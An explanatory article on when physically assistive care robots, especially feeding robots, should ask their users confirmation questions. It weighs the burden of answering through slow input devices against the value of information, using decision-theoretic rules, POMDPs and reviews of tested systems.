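# The burden of confirmation questions in care robotics: fatigue, interruption and when to ask

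## Care robots, their questions and what an answer costs

A physically assistive robot helps a person with a disability through physical tasks such as feeding them, dressing them, fetching things from the floor or steadying them as they walk. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) distinguishes it from the socially assistive robot, which offers company, encouragement or therapy. The 87 papers it reviews focus mainly on getting around, eating and housework. About a million people in the United States cannot eat without help, according to *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024).

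These robots are often unsure what the care recipient (the person the robot physically helps) wants, or how to do it. The care recipient could usually settle the matter with an answer, but each question takes effort and attention, sometimes a lot. A robot that never asks, though, will sometimes spear the wrong fruit or push a loaded fork towards someone in mid-sentence. Some mistakes are more serious, and Nanavati and colleagues mention choking and cuts as possible results of a feeding failure.

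### One bite of a robot-fed meal

The feeding robot in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) is a convenient example because the paper describes it phase by phase. The robot is a jointed arm that holds a fork, with a force sensor on the fork and a camera at the wrist. In the laboratory, it fed pieces of apple, strawberry and cantaloupe to ten people with mobility impairments.

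Each bite begins with the care recipient naming a piece of food or letting the robot pick one at random. Only the care recipient knows what they feel like eating next.

The robot then picks up the food. The arm moves above the plate, the camera points down, and the fork goes in either vertically or at a tilt. Which angle will hold the food depends on the food itself, and foods differ in shape, softness, size and texture. Banerjee and colleagues, whose own robot chooses among six ways of picking food up, point out that a typical grocery store stocks over 40,000 different items, so a robot will keep encountering foods it has never handled.

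Once the food is on the fork, the arm turns the camera towards the person's face and must determine when to approach. Bhattacharjee's team programmed it to wait for an open mouth because caregivers said they watch for the same sign. The sign is hard to detect when the food blocks the camera or the person's posture turns their face away. When the person is eating with others, an open mouth may also just mean that they are talking.

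Finally, the robot brings the bite to the mouth with the fork level or tilted. The right angle depends on the person's body. For two participants with little or no neck movement, the team had to recalibrate the system to end the transfer inside the mouth. Once the fork is in position, the robot announces that the food is ready, waits a fixed time and withdraws.

The care recipient is the authority on which food to choose and when the robot should approach. They are also well placed to advise on the angle of the fork, but they may be wrong about it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues assumed that a person's choice of action would generally work, and tuned their system so that either way of skewering would succeed. They acknowledge that people outside the laboratory may not be as expert.

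### Four kinds of question

The idea of a robot that asks its user questions came from remote driving. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) observed in *Robot, asker of questions* that a robot in difficulty often needs only a little advice but has no way to ask for it. Under their scheme, "collaborative control", a wheeled robot asked its driver for help with seeing and judging. It would stop before a gap, send a camera image and ask whether it could drive through. A feeding robot can work in the same way, but the person answering its questions is also the person being fed.

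A robot asks a clarification question to find out which of several things the person wants ("Apple, strawberry or cantaloupe?") or how it should proceed ("Straight down or tilted?"). In a confirmation question, the robot proposes its most likely choice and asks for a yes or no, as in "Shall I pick up the strawberry?" A yes settles the matter, but a no only rules out that choice, so the robot often has to follow up with a clarification question.

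A robot can also wait to ask questions until something has gone wrong. One of Bhattacharjee's participants, P4, preferred the robot to act by itself "unless there was an error", and suggested that after a failed pick-up it should ask him how to proceed. The robot then asks only when it needs help, but the failure has already happened. The person may also have to do more than choose from a menu. One of the questions that Banerjee and colleagues tested asks the person to explain in their own words why the attempt failed.

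Finally, a preference question asked in advance settles a matter for a whole meal or longer. Another participant, P1, wanted to give one command and have the robot decide everything else, except that he wanted to control how fast it moved, since "Everyone feeds themselves in life at different speeds". A robot could ask about speed before the first bite, but it could not sensibly ask then which piece of fruit he would want at each later point in the meal.

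### Levels of autonomy and a count of inputs

The number of these questions depends on how much the robot decides alone. Nanavati and colleagues describe a robot's level of autonomy by whether the robot or the person does the sensing, the planning and the acting. Bhattacharjee's team built three levels into one feeding robot. Under full autonomy, the care recipient chooses the food and the robot does the rest. Under low autonomy, the person also chooses the fork's angle for the pick-up and for the transfer, and tells the robot when to approach. Under partial autonomy, the robot takes over just one of the phases (pick-up, timing or transfer).

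Even at low autonomy, the robot still plans and carries out every movement. One participant, who had access to a similar arm without any autonomy, estimated that he would need about 45 minutes to handle a single piece of fruit with it. The trials in the study took a minute and a half on average.

An illustrative count shows what the levels mean over a meal. Suppose that a meal has 40 bites, a round number chosen for the arithmetic and not a measurement. Low autonomy takes four inputs a bite:

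4 inputs × 40 bites = 160 inputs a meal.

With full autonomy, a 40-bite meal takes 40 inputs, and adding one confirmation question per bite would double that to 80. At a minute and a half per bite, the meal lasts an hour, so 160 inputs would mean one about every 22 seconds. A burden that looks negligible for one question may therefore matter over a meal, though this doesn't prove that people would rather have fewer inputs. Participants in the study did not clearly prefer more autonomy.

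### How an answer reaches the robot

Many people can answer a question at the table with a word or a nod, but care recipients often have to use an assistive device. In Bhattacharjee's study, some participants touched a tablet with a handheld tool, and some pressed a button with their heads. The two with little or no neck movement used sip-and-puff, which controls a device through air drawn or blown through a tube. Other care recipients could use switch scanning. *Telling tales*, an article on communication aids, describes scanning with a switch on a wheelchair's headrest. The screen highlights one row of options after another until the person presses the switch, then moves through the items in that row until they press again.

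Typing speed is a rough measure of how slow these channels are. Koester and Arthanat's *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments* pooled the results of 39 studies. The last column below is calculated from its averages.

| Channel | People measured | Average words per minute | Time for a five-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 50 | 15.4 | 19 seconds |
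| Physical keyboard | 164 | 12.5 | 24 seconds |
| On-screen keyboard with a cursor | 52 | 4.2 | 1 minute 11 seconds |
| On-screen keyboard with switch scanning | 34 | 1.7 | 3 minutes |
| Brain-computer interface | 4 | 0.66 | about 7½ minutes |

Typing by eye gaze is also among the slower methods. In *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) report that its speed is usually below 10 words a minute, compared with up to 190 for ordinary English speech. They say the main obstacles to typing faster are tired eyes and the time each keystroke takes.

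These figures overstate the effort of answering a question with a short menu, because nobody has to spell anything. Choosing between two options on a screen may take one press of a switch. The person still has to wait for the highlight to reach the right option, and *A Performance Evaluation of Nomon* (2022), a study of an alternative to scanning, notes that a fast scan invites false selections while a scan slow enough for precision wastes time. In feeding, a false selection gives the robot a wrong answer with nothing to indicate the error. An open question, such as a request to explain a failed pick-up, still requires anyone who cannot speak the answer to spell it out.

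Speech is the fastest channel in the table, but it has drawbacks at a meal. Like sip-and-puff, it needs the user's mouth, which may be full. Nanavati and colleagues note that voice control can work badly in noisy or social settings. The voice interface in Bhattacharjee's study also required a fixed opening, so users who wanted a piece of apple had to say "Alexa, ask the robot to feed me an apple". More generally, *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) calls it paradoxical that the people who most need a sophisticated device tend to have the least capacity to control its complexity. Any robot that asks questions to make up for its own limits faces this problem.

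### Workload, interruption, annoyance and fatigue

Answering a robot's question can burden a person in several ways, which need not rise and fall together. One is query workload, the mental, physical and time effort that a person reports from answering. Banerjee and colleagues also asked people to draw a box around a piece of food on a screen, which plausibly takes more effort than picking the food's name from a list.

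Interruption cost is the loss from being drawn away from something else, and it can be large even when the answer is easy. It can also be high for one person and very low for another using the same interface. P2 in Bhattacharjee's study said that the voice interface interrupted him and made conversation harder during a shared meal, while P4 liked being able to tell the robot what he wanted and carry on talking. P3 found the screen "too distracting during conversation".

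In Fong and colleagues' study, a small light blinked on the driver's handheld screen when the robot had a question, and the driver had to stop driving to open and answer it. Some drivers left questions waiting for long periods, especially in tight spaces, while others stopped what they were doing each time to answer.

Annoyance is irritation at being asked, and the same drivers gave the clearest examples. The robot stopped and asked for a new safety level whenever its battery voltage fell below a threshold. Because voltage fluctuates during driving, the robot asked repeatedly. Answering took a moment, but one driver reported feeling "All right I answered it once, so go away", and another compared the questions to spam and ignored them. A third driver, asked a similar question about temperature, set the limit very high so that the robot would not bother her again, so the setting reflected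 her impatience more than the right temperature.

Fatigue is a gradual decline in energy or willingness over many questions. The robot asked one driver, called Picard in the paper, about temperature, a narrow passage and speed in quick succession. He said he was tired of answering and ignored the robot until it would not move without a reply. Experienced users were less satisfied than novices, mainly because they grew tired of the questions. Fong and colleagues concluded that human help is "a limited resource" and that a robot that asks too often will lose it.

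This study is weak evidence about care settings. Eight volunteers took part for about an hour each, and the experimenters observed and interviewed them, provoking some of the robot's questions with false sensor readings. The study shows that people can react in these ways to a robot's questions, but not how many questions it takes or whether someone who depends on the robot for dinner would react the same way.

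Researchers usually measure the burden with a questionnaire, most often the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland based it on 16 experiments that ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, they also compare the six in pairs, choosing which of the two contributed more to the workload, and these choices set the weights for an overall average. Many researchers skip the weighting and take the plain average, known as the "raw" TLX.

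An average of this kind can hide annoyance, because only one of the six scales, frustration, measures it directly. For example, if someone rated a robot's questions at 80 out of 100 for frustration and 10 on each of the other five scales, the raw score would be (80 + 5 × 10) / 6, or about 22, which looks like a light task. A single rating at the end of a session also cannot show fatigue, which requires repeated ratings, and it can miss how the questions affected the conversation they interrupted.

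Banerjee and colleagues dealt with part of this by asking for ratings after every question, on a shortened version of the scale. Their results help show whether answering is a greater burden for care recipients. On a normalised score, 14 people with mobility limitations and three occupational therapists who imitated such limitations averaged 0.40, against 0.36 for 89 people without limitations. The difference was statistically significant but small, and scores varied far more within each group (the standard deviations were close to 0.3). The online sessions lasted about an hour and a half and included transcribing video, which may have discouraged some people with the slowest input methods from taking part. The gap may therefore not be small for someone who answers by switch scanning.

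Even a good workload score measures only the burden a question places on the person answering it. Fong and colleagues proposed also measuring the information that each exchange conveys, in order to decide when asking "can provide significant benefit". Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer the value of information, which is how much better the robot's decision is expected to be with the answer than without it.

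## When a question is worth its cost

In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate what an answer is worth, mostly with business decisions in mind. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000), first published in 1961, used the theory of probability and preference to study the economics of sampling, where a firm must decide how much evidence to pay for before it acts. In 1966, Ronald Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. The most anyone should pay is the profit they expect with the clairvoyant's help minus the profit they expect without it.

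Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract, and he returned to it in a 1967 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). The company doesn't know what the work will cost or how low its competitors will bid. With its best bid, it expects a profit of 27/96 of a unit of money. Learning its own cost would raise the expected profit to 28/96, so this information is worth 1/96. Learning the lowest competing bid would raise it to 54/96, so this information is worth 27/96. The company is uncertain about both quantities, but knowing the competing bid would improve its own bid far more.

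Howard also calculated that learning the cost would make no difference to the profit with probability 19/32 and would reduce it with probability 7/32. The value of information is an average over everything the decision-maker might hear, calculated before hearing any of it. So if a robot asks "Shall I pick up the strawberry?" and the person says yes, the question may have been worth asking even though it changed nothing.

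On average, free information cannot hurt someone who uses it well. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove a version of this for software assistants. The assistant can always keep its original choice after getting an answer, so its expected result is at least as good as before, and better if some possible answer would lead to a better choice. If every answer would lead to the same choice, the information has no value. The proof assumes that the assistant interprets answers correctly and that asking changes only the information it has. A question during a meal can also let the food go cold, and that loss has to be counted against asking.

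### The rule for two options

Suppose a robot has to choose between a strawberry and a piece of apple for a person. Let p be the probability the robot assigns to the person wanting the strawberry, with p at least one half, so that strawberry is the favoured option. Let q be the answer reliability, here the probability that the person's answer states what they want. Assume q is also at least one half and is the same whichever fruit they want. The stake D is how much better the right choice is for the person than the wrong one, and c is the cost of the question in the same units.

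Count a wrong choice as 0 and a right one as D. If the robot acts now, it picks the strawberry and expects p × D. If it asks and follows the answer, it is right with probability q and expects q × D. The question is therefore worth

D × (q − p), or zero if q is below p.

The value is zero when q is below p because the answer "apple" would lower the robot's belief in the strawberry but leave it above one half, so the robot would pick the strawberry anyway. The robot should ask only if the value is greater than c.

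The table gives the value of a question when D is 20. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Belief in the favoured option | Perfect answer | 90% reliable | 80% reliable | 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a question costs 1. At a belief of 0.7, a perfect answer is worth 6, so the robot should clearly ask. An answer that is 80% reliable is worth 2, which is still more than the cost, but one that is 70% reliable is worth nothing. At a belief of 0.95, even a perfect answer is worth only 1, the same as the cost.

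Equivalently, the robot should ask only while its confidence p is below q − c/D. In this example c/D is 0.05, so if answers are 80% reliable, the robot should stop asking once it is 75% sure.

The reliability of a person's answer depends a good deal on what the robot asks about. When it asks which fruit the person wants, errors will come mainly from slips, such as selecting the wrong fruit by accident. When it asks about the fork's angle, its own estimate may be more accurate than the person's answer. If the robot is 90% confident in the angle and the person would be right 70% of the time, asking only adds to the person's work.

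Trusting answers too much is worse than wasting a question. Suppose the robot's belief is 0.7 and it treats answers as 95% reliable when they are really 60% reliable. It will follow the answer and lose an average of 20 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 2, plus the cost of asking. This matters because reliability may fall when questions are frequent, and because some people tend to say yes to whatever the robot proposes.

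### Acting first and letting the person correct

The robot can also act on its best guess and leave the person to put it right, which is called act-then-correct. Let k be the cost of a correction, including the effort of objecting, the delay and any mess, and suppose that the correction fully repairs the mistake. The robot guesses wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting first costs (1 − p) × k on average. A question costs c every time. Even a perfect answer is therefore worth buying only when

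c < (1 − p) × k.

With p at 0.7 and c at 1, asking makes sense only if the burden of a correction is more than about 3.3. If answers are imperfect, some mistakes will need correcting even after a question, and the condition becomes c < (q − p) × k. This is the earlier rule with k in place of D, because when the person can repair a mistake, only the burden of the repair is at stake.

Placing a cup is a good case for acting first, since asking about the position of every cup would be a nuisance. If the robot puts the cup slightly too far away, the person can say "closer" and the robot moves it. At a correction cost of 2, acting first has an average cost of 0.6, which is less than the cost of asking.

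An allergen is different because no correction can undo swallowing it. The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in severity, so the simple formula no longer applies and each expected loss must be calculated separately. Suppose the robot is 98% sure a dish contains no nuts, and that serving nuts would be a loss of 1,000 and withholding a safe dish a loss of 5. Serving the dish then has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and withholding it has an expected loss of 0.98 × 5 = 4.9. Without an answer, the robot should withhold the dish, even at 98% confidence. A perfect answer is worth 4.9 because it removes the expected loss from withholding a safe dish. The robot may need to ask whoever cooked the meal, since the care recipient knows about the allergy but not necessarily what is in the sauce.

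A wrong fork angle is easy to correct while the fork is still some distance from the mouth. Once the fork is inside, the person cannot easily speak or use a sip-and-puff tube, so they may have no way to object. The robot should therefore settle any serious doubt before the fork goes in, and the person needs a way to stop it without using their mouth, such as a button by the head.

The input device also affects the comparison. Someone who can say "no, the apple" can correct a robot about as easily as answer its question. For someone who uses switch scanning, spelling out a correction takes far longer than choosing from a menu. A robot that acts before asking would suit that person badly unless it also offered a menu of corrections.

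Nguyen-Hien's team tested this trade-off in text, without a robot. Assistants built on language models had to answer ambiguous questions from a simulated user. In one version the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, and in the other the user could correct it. The team built an assistant that estimates the value of asking and the value of acting, including what it would learn from a correction. When corrections were possible, this assistant asked fewer clarifying questions, and its questions and corrections combined were fewer than the questions it asked when corrections weren't possible. The other methods compared on the same small language model needed more questions and more corrections. However, the simulated user corrected every answer it judged wrong, while a tired person might eat the wrong piece of fruit without correcting the robot.

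### Confidence thresholds and information gain

Asking whenever the robot's confidence falls below a fixed threshold is simpler, but a single threshold cannot suit decisions with very different stakes. Suppose the threshold is 80%, answers are perfect and a question costs 1. If the robot is 75% sure where the person wants a cup and the stake is 2, it asks, although the answer is worth only 0.5. If it is 95% sure whether to bring the fork to the mouth level or tilted, and the stake is 100 because the wrong angle could hurt, it doesn't ask, although an answer would be worth 5. With perfect answers, the break-even confidence is 1 − c/D, where c is the cost of the question and D is the stake, which gives 50% for the cup and 99% for the fork.

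A fixed threshold can still work well within one task if the stakes hardly vary and someone has tuned it sensibly. The designer also doesn't have to assign a number to how bad a spilled drink would be, although the choice of threshold implies one.

Another approach is to ask the question with the greatest expected information gain, which is the one whose answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty most on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when the robot is certain and one bit when two options are equally likely. If the robot has no idea whether the cup should go on the left or the right, a perfect answer gains one bit. If it is 90% sure of the fork's angle, a perfect answer gains only about 0.47 bits. A robot that maximises information gain would therefore ask about the cup, even though, with the same stakes as before, that answer is worth 1 and the answer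 about the fork is worth 10.

*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) describes choosing observations by their entropy as an "indirect" measure of the value of information. In the sensor networks it studies, the user wants to reduce uncertainty about places that have no sensor, whereas a person at dinner wants the right bite. Nguyen-Hien's team show mathematically that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the only reward is an accurate belief, asking carries no penalty and the assistant learns nothing from acting.

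Subtracting a question's cost from its information gain still leaves out the harm a wrong movement could cause. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this subtraction for a robot that learns preferences by showing people two or more movements and asking which they prefer. The robot stops asking when even its best question has a cost greater than its information gain. The cost can include the time needed to answer, how hard the question is to interpret and how many similar questions the person has already seen.

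In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a kitchen robot decides when to ask by comparing its uncertainty with an interruption cost. This cost is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages questions in quick succession. The robot scales the cost to the number of meals the person might be making, so in effect it asks when its uncertainty is a large enough share of the maximum possible. The test doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong guess, so the robot would apply it in the same way to a choice between red and white sauce as to a choice between sauces with and without nuts.

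Information gain still has advantages. A robot that learns preferences in advance often cannot know which later decisions those preferences will affect, so it cannot calculate how much a mistake would matter. Bıyık's method also tends to avoid questions that people cannot answer. A robot that tried to halve the range of possible speeds might ask whether someone would prefer it to move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and hardly anyone could tell the difference. Bıyık's method gives this question a low score because it subtracts the person's likely uncertainty about the answer from the robot's uncertainty about what they will say.

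In text experiments with a small language model and no corrections, the assistant that used the value of information scored up to 0.55 for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 5.6 questions. The version that used information gain asked as many as nine and stayed below 0.54, and the one with an uncertainty threshold scored 0.52 with about four. When the user could make corrections, information gain scored 0.58 and the value of information 0.57, but information gain needed 6.9 questions and corrections in total, compared with 3.6. The differences in correctness are small, but the usable range is also narrow, since an assistant that had seen the right answer scored only about 0.62. The saving in questions is larger and matters more to someone who has to answer them. However, a language model played the user, and another judged the answers.

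### Several questions in a row

With more than two options, the robot can offer a menu or confirm one option at a time. Suppose it gives the strawberry a probability of 0.5, the apple 0.3 and the cantaloupe 0.2, the stake is again 20, and the person always answers correctly. A menu of all three is worth 10, because it raises the chance of being right from 0.5 to 1. Asking only "Strawberry?" is worth 6, because after a no the robot still has to guess between the other two. If it asks "Apple?" after a no, the two questions together are worth as much as the menu, and the person answers 1.5 questions on average. Confirming one fruit at a time therefore takes less effort on average if using the menu takes more than 1.5 times the effort of answering yes or no.

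The standard model for planning a series of choices like this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state, the robot takes an action, and the result brings a reward or a penalty. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the robot cannot see the whole state. Here it cannot see what the person wants, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possibility, and updates it after every answer. Asking is one of the robot's actions, and it changes the belief without moving any food. Solving the POMDP means finding a plan that specifies, for every belief the robot might hold, whether to ask, what to ask or how to act, so as to maximize the expected total of rewards minus penalties over the whole meal.

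In practice an exact solution is rarely feasible. As Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton explain in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013), choosing even the next observation properly means considering every sequence that might follow it. Ten possible yes-or-no questions give 5,760 sequences of three different questions and their answers. Practitioners therefore usually make a "myopic" calculation, which treats the next question as the last. Nguyen-Hien's assistant does the same, which they list as a limitation.

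A robot that looks only one question ahead can stay silent when it should ask. In the earlier case, D is 20, the robot's belief in the strawberry is 0.7, answers are 70% reliable and a question costs 1. One answer alone is worth nothing, so this robot never asks. But if the answer is "apple", which happens with probability 0.42, the belief falls to exactly 0.5, where a second answer is worth 4. A plan to ask once, and again only if the first answer is "apple", is therefore worth 0.42 × 4 = 1.68. It costs 1.42 on average, so it is just worth following.

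Krause and Guestrin (2014) explain in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that many ways of scoring observations have diminishing returns, meaning that each new observation adds less than it would have added earlier. When this holds, choosing the best next observation each time achieves at least about 63% of the best possible result. The value of information has no such guarantee, because the decider may need several observations before it changes its action. Howard's bidding example shows a small effect of the same kind, with two pieces of information worth 1/96 and 27/96 separately but 29/96 together, slightly more than their sum of 28/96. Information gain is easier to plan with in the problem Bıyık and colleagues studied, because there it does have diminishing returns. They use this property to limit how far choosing questions one at a time can fall behind the best sequence.

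The two-question plan depends on errors in the two answers being independent. That is plausible for a slip with a switch, but someone who misunderstood the question the first time will probably misunderstand it again. They may also resent being asked twice, which would add to the burden of the second question and could easily cancel a gain of 0.26.

A robot that considers only the next action can undervalue questions about lasting preferences. Suppose it is 70% sure how fast someone wants the fork to move, and the wrong speed carries a penalty of 1 per bite. A perfect answer is worth 0.3 for the next bite, which is less than the penalty for asking, but it is worth 12 over 40 bites if the person doesn't change their mind. A robot that evaluates each question separately can also ask too often, because it may overlook that one question makes the next more tiresome. Ghose's rising interruption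 cost and Bıyık's count of similar questions are simple ways to allow for this.

### Who sets the numbers, and what they leave out

At present, the designer often chooses c. In Ghose's system, the programmers set the highest and lowest interruption costs and how quickly the cost falls. But Bhattacharjee's participants showed that the same interface can interrupt one person far more than another. In another paper in Howard and Matheson's collection, Howard argues that only the person at risk, or an agent they appoint, may ethically use methods like these to decide about risks to that person's life. He was writing about the risk of death, but it is also hard to see why a stranger should decide how much effort a meal is worth to the person eating it.

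Few people could put a number on how much of a burden a question is, and finding out would take more questions. But they may not need to. Nguyen-Hien's assistant lets users set how many words they are willing to read and write in a message, and applies no penalty to messages within that limit. A feeding robot could offer a setting such as "ask me less often". People may choose it out of impatience, as one of Fong's drivers did with the temperature limit, so they should be able to change it easily, and the robot should not treat it as a considered judgement about danger.

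Some people will object to putting switch presses and choking on one scale, because enough saved presses would then justify a risk of choking. Howard answers with a thought experiment about a pill that kills painlessly with a probability of, say, 1 in 10,000 and comes with a payment of $1,000. A person may regard their life as infinitely valuable in a moral sense and still reasonably accept a small risk for a benefit. The price they put on it applies only to small probabilities and does not imply that they would sell their life outright at the same rate. A companion paper extends the method to disability and serious injury.

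If a designer refused to weigh choking against the burden of questions and treated it as infinitely bad, any doubt would justify another question whenever the answer might reduce the risk, and the person might never get to eat. The designer could instead require confirmation for a few grave risks and use the calculation for everything else. That seems sensible, but someone still has to decide how small a doubt the robot may ignore, which implicitly means weighing those grave risks against the burden of asking.

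The rule also assumes that a question's only benefit is the information it provides, but people may like being consulted, and some participants in laboratory studies value control over the robot. Subtracting the value of being asked from c accounts for this. If answering takes an effort of 1 and being asked is worth 1.5 to someone, then c is −0.5, and the robot should ask even when it expects to learn nothing.

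But a person who discovers that the robot would have picked the strawberry whatever they said will probably stop enjoying the question. For asking to mean much, the robot may have to follow answers it has reason to think are wrong. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that a level fork will work best, the person would choose the best angle 80% of the time, and the stake is 20. Following the person's choice then loses 2 more on average, in dropped or awkward bites, than following the robot's. Some people would gladly accept that to decide how food enters their own mouth.

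## Systems that calculate whether to ask, and how they were tested

Care robots were among the first systems to be given a numerical penalty for asking questions. In *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (2000), Roy, Pineau and Thrun worked on a nursing-home robot whose speech recogniser often made errors. They modelled the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the hidden state is what the person wants. The robot received a large reward for doing what the person had asked, a small penalty for asking a confirmation question and a large penalty for driving to the wrong place. Under this scheme, the robot confirms more often as speech recognition gets worse. In a small trial, it made fewer mistakes than a dialogue manager that treated the recogniser's output as correct.

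The designers had set those penalties by hand, along with the rest of the robot's model of its user. Doshi and Roy tried to reduce this guesswork for a robotic wheelchair in *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management* (2007). Their system started with a rough model of the user, then revised both the model and its plan for when to ask as the conversation went on. It did better than a hand-coded model in simulation and on the wheelchair.

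The nursing-home model applies the same penalty to every confirmation question, whether it is the first of the day or the fiftieth. Later systems vary the penalty or calculate the benefit of a question more carefully, but their designers have tested them mostly on simulated people.

### Easy questions and a rule for stopping

A robot that learns someone's preferences by showing them pairs of movements must choose from a huge number of possible questions. A common method in 2019, "volume removal", tries to pick the question whose answer will rule out the most hypotheses about the person. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question scores higher under this method's formula than showing the person the same movement twice. The answer to that question is completely unpredictable, and unpredictability raises a question's score whether or not the answer would be informative.

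Information gain avoids this because it subtracts the person's uncertainty from the robot's. Suppose the robot cannot predict which of two movements someone will choose, so its uncertainty is one bit. If the movements look almost the same, the person's uncertainty is also about one bit, and the gain is close to zero. If one movement is fast and the other slow, most people will know which they prefer, and the gain is close to one bit.

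The robot can stop asking for good once even its best question would be more of a burden than a benefit. Returns diminish with each question, so no later question can be expected to teach the robot more than the best one would now, and asking several would not be worthwhile either.

This argument holds only if the burden of a question doesn't fall later. If a person's irritation fades after a rest, a question that isn't worth asking now may be worth asking in half an hour. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a robot that scores answers by how much they improve its decisions, because two answers together can be useful when one alone is not.

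Bıyık's team tested the rule on simulated people in four tasks, including one with a car and one with a robot arm reaching past obstacles. The rule gave a lower penalty to questions in which the two movements differed mainly in one respect, because these should be easier to interpret. The team used 100 simulated people to set the overall level of the penalty, so that the robot would stop asking at about the point where its learning levelled off. With 100 other simulated people, the robot stopped close to the best point. This is a fair test of whether the rule works once the penalty is set, but the team based the penalty on how fast the robot learned and did not estimate how much the questions bothered anyone.

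In a separate comparison, 15 people worked with simulated tasks and 12 with a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, without knowing which were which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Everyone answered all 30 questions, so the comparison did not test the stopping rule.

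### A price that falls with time

The kitchen robot built by Ghose and colleagues accounts for people's recovery from interruptions with an interruption cost that jumps after each question and then declines. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 over ten cooking steps, and that the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a fraction of the maximum, exceeds the cost. If it has narrowed four possible meals to two equally likely ones, its uncertainty is half the maximum, so it stays silent for seven steps after its last question and asks at the eighth.

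Waiting can make a question unnecessary, a benefit the formula leaves out. If the person reaches for a tomato while cooking, the robot may no longer need to ask about the sauce. The robot keeps fetching things on its best guess while it waits, so waiting does little harm only if a wrong guess is easy to undo.

Ghose's team ran 967 simulated cooking sessions, averaging about 23 steps each. In each session, a simulated cook made one of 30 recipes, and the robot didn't have the list of recipes. The robot asked roughly two questions per session. Its leading guess about the meal was right at 57.5% of steps without questions and at 75% or 79% with them, depending on the language model. Unnecessary steps fell from 4.9 per session to 4.1 or 3.1.

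Some of the remaining mistakes seem to have happened because the robot didn't know how to make the dish. When the team gave it the full list of recipes and many ways of preparing each one, it took 0.12 unnecessary steps per session without asking any questions, even though its leading guess was still wrong about a third of the time. Asking about 1.2 questions per session removed these mistakes too.

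Ghose's team tested the physical version in three trials with members of the research group who had not worked on the project. In one, the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl, and correctly moved towards making a salad after hearing "the bowl". The person still marked one of its later actions, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation per step, which would itself be a burden at a meal. The team did not study how people perceive the questions, and left that to future work.

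The penalty for interrupting doesn't accumulate, so the fortieth well-spaced question is penalized no more than the second. The robot would therefore make no allowance for a person being worn out by the end of a meal.

### Simulating the answer before asking

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their assistant REVOIR. Before asking a question, it works out what the person might reply and what it would do next. It might do this, for example, when someone asks for porridge without saying which milk they want.

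REVOIR first uses a language model to list what the person might mean and score how well each possibility fits the conversation so far. The program then turns these scores into probabilities, for example 0.6 for oat milk and 0.4 for cow's milk.

The model then writes several candidate questions. For each question, it simulates one answer from someone who wants oat milk and another from someone who wants cow's milk. After each simulated answer, the program updates its probabilities and plans an action, and the model grades the result. The value of asking is the average grade minus a penalty for the exchange. If the right milk scores 1, the wrong milk scores 0 and the penalty is 0.1, asking is worth 0.9. Acting immediately is worth only 0.6, so REVOIR asks.

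The comparison changes if the person can correct the assistant afterwards. In its question-answering tests, REVOIR took the probability of a correction to be one minus the probability of its leading guess, which is 0.4 here. If a correction costs 0.1, acting is worth

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96,

so the assistant should use oat milk without asking. If a correction costs 0.3, acting is worth 0.88 and it should ask. The shortcut depends on the assistant being about as confident as it deserves to be. An assistant that is wrongly sure of itself will expect few corrections and will need many.

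The team also tested REVOIR on household tasks, but without corrections. They used ADAPT, a text simulation of a kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant prepares breakfast for a person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. A language model played this person and answered the assistant's questions using the list of preferences. The score is the percentage of preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. Other researchers had trained the fine-tuned model in the table specifically to ask questions in this task.

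| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 to 9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

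REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more of the preferences than the fine-tuned model and asked about a fifth as many questions. It had to ask them all before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way. The figure for new people is fairer because the examples were the preference lists of the familiar people. In the first column, the right list was therefore already among the examples, although REVOIR didn't know which one it was.

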